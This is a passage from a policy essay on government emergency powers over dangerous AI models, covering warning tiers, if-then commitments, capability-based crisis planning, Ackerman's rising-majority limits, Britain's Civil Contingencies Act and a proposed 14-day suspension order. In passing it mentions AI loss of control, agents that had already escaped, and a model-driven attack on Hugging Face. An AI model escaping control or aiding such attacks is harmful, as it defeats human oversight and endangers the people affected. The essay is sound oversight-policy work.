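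Several levels of warning may work better than a single trigger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five. The first is normal operation, the second covers warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and the third includes isolated incidents in real use. Officials could increase monitoring at a low level and save compulsory shutdowns for a high one. They might still disagree about which level applies. For example, the Hugging Face attack began in a controlled test but harmed an outside company.

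### Planning by threshold or by capability

An if-then commitment sets the response to a danger before it appears. For instance, a developer might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will not release it until stronger safeguards are in place. Nobody has to predict when a model will gain that ability, and officials have less room to treat a favoured company leniently. Winter and Bullock recommend that regulators write such conditional rules.

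But someone has to choose the threshold and check whether a model has crossed it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) points out that developers' thresholds differ and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model crosses one. Companies may also back away from costly promises. Under Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy, any slowdown depends on whether rivals also take verifiable measures.

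Mengesha and colleagues would instead start from the capabilities a government needs. They imagine many different crises and ask which capabilities each would require, such as identifying an AI system or cutting off its computing power. Britain's pandemic planning shows why the range of crises needs to be wide. Pandemic flu topped the country's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as Covid-19.

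In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 possible government capabilities. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 at once, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. Governments also seemed less able to improvise in those scenarios than in cyberattacks or biological attacks. Each judgement rested on at most two ratings, so the numbers are only illustrative. But coordination ranked near the top under most of the strategies the team considered, so a government could appoint a lead agency and build contacts with AI companies before deciding how much risk it will accept.

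Their method has no trigger for action, which they acknowledge is a real limit. Officials can use if-then rules to decide when to act, and planning by capability to work out what they must be able to do by then. A government needs both, because a clear threshold is useless if nobody can stop the model that crosses it.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed limits on emergency powers in *The Emergency Constitution*. The executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature is not sitting. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Each further two-month extension would need a larger majority, first 60 percent, then 70, then 80.

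Ackerman's plan reverses the American system, in which a president can renew an emergency alone. A minority of just over 20 percent could end an emergency after six or seven months, and politicians would have to defend the emergency in public before each vote. Judges would enforce the limits, and the government would compensate innocent people it detained.

Ackerman recognized the main objection, that officials with a convenient emergency procedure might use it for moderate problems that ordinary law could handle ("If you build it, they will come"). He thought having no such procedure would be worse, because serious attacks would come often enough that judges who stretched the law in each crisis would do permanent damage. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, were more suspicious of treating emergencies as a reason to set aside the normal constitution.

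Ackerman's requirement of rising majorities fits AI imperfectly. He had occasional terrorist attacks in mind, whereas Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life. A terrorist emergency also tends to fade, but a dangerous model is no safer after eight months unless its developer fixes it or defenses improve. The plan therefore suits an order meant to gain time, and Congress should deal with a lasting danger through ordinary law.

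### The tests in British law

Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* defines an emergency mainly by its effects, which include loss of life and disruption of power, communications or health services. Ministers could therefore use it against an AI-powered attack even though it does not mention AI. They may make emergency regulations if an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, and the regulations are both necessary and urgently needed. They must also state that each measure is proportionate and compatible with human rights.

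Parliament has a strong check on the regulations. They expire after 30 days at most, or sooner if both houses do not approve them within seven days of receiving them. If Parliament is on a long break, it must return within five days. The Act also bars ministers from using the regulations to ban strikes, conscript people or amend the Human Rights Act.

The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* has gaps too. Ministers can make new regulations after the old ones expire, and they can take or destroy property without compensation. They may also be able to use other laws, and strict limits on one power do little good if officials can easily choose another with weaker limits. BASW's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, a guide for social workers, notes that the government suspended some care duties during the pandemic without using the Act.

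### A 14-day order, step by step

Suppose Congress let the government suspend one closed model for 14 days, and outside testers then reported that the model could help people attack hospital computers. The design below combines Ackerman's limits, the British tests, and lessons from the Fable 5 shutdown.

| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | A testing agency confirms the danger in writing | The agency's technical head |
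| Day 1 | The suspension begins, and the company receives the evidence | The commerce secretary |
| By day 5 | The company can challenge the evidence at a hearing | A federal judge |
| By day 7 | Congress receives a report and can end the order | Congress |
| End of day 14 | The order expires | Nobody needs to act |
| Days 15 to 44 | One extension is possible, on fresh evidence | The judge |
| From day 45 | Any further extension needs a vote | Both houses of Congress |

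Two offices would have to agree before the order took effect, so the commerce secretary could not suspend a model over a political quarrel without the testing agency's support. A president who could fire the agency's head might still get around this protection, which makes the judge's review more important. The judge would need clearance to see secret evidence.

The agency would have to show that a second team had reproduced the result, that attackers could not get similar help from models already available, that serious harm could happen soon, and that a milder step, such as blocking certain requests or limiting access to approved security staff, would not be enough. The requirement about available models would probably have ruled out the Fable 5 order if Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5.

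The order would stop ordinary customers from using the model and end most internal use, but let the developer's safety staff of any nationality keep working on a repair. Approved hospitals and software makers could keep using the model to fix their systems. The government would also have to say what it expected defenders to do during the 14 days.

The model would return on day 15 unless the judge had approved an extension. To get one, the government would have to show that the danger remained and explain what the company and defenders had done. The commerce secretary could not issue a new order on the same evidence, which would close the gap in the British law. Congress would also need to forbid officials from using export controls or other emergency laws for the same purpose.

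From day 45, Congress could apply Ackerman's rising majorities, starting with a simple majority and requiring more votes every two months. But if the voting rule were set by ordinary law, a later Congress could repeal it. Legislators may also be poor judges of a technical dispute about one company's product. If the model still seemed dangerous after six weeks, it would be better to move the case to a regulator with published standards and normal appeals.

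Compensating developers for unjustified orders would make officials more careful. If a suspended model earned $20 million a day in profit, a 14-day order would cost its developer $280 million. The government could pay that amount if a court found that the evidence had never justified the order, and pay nothing if the company had hidden the danger. The money should come from general public funds, because a small testing agency that had to pay from its own budget might hesitate in a real emergency.

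This order would work best on a closed model that criminals were about to misuse. It could not recall an open-weight model or stop agents that had already escaped. Even a perfectly drafted order would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but it could have stopped OpenAI from running similar tests until the company had better controls.
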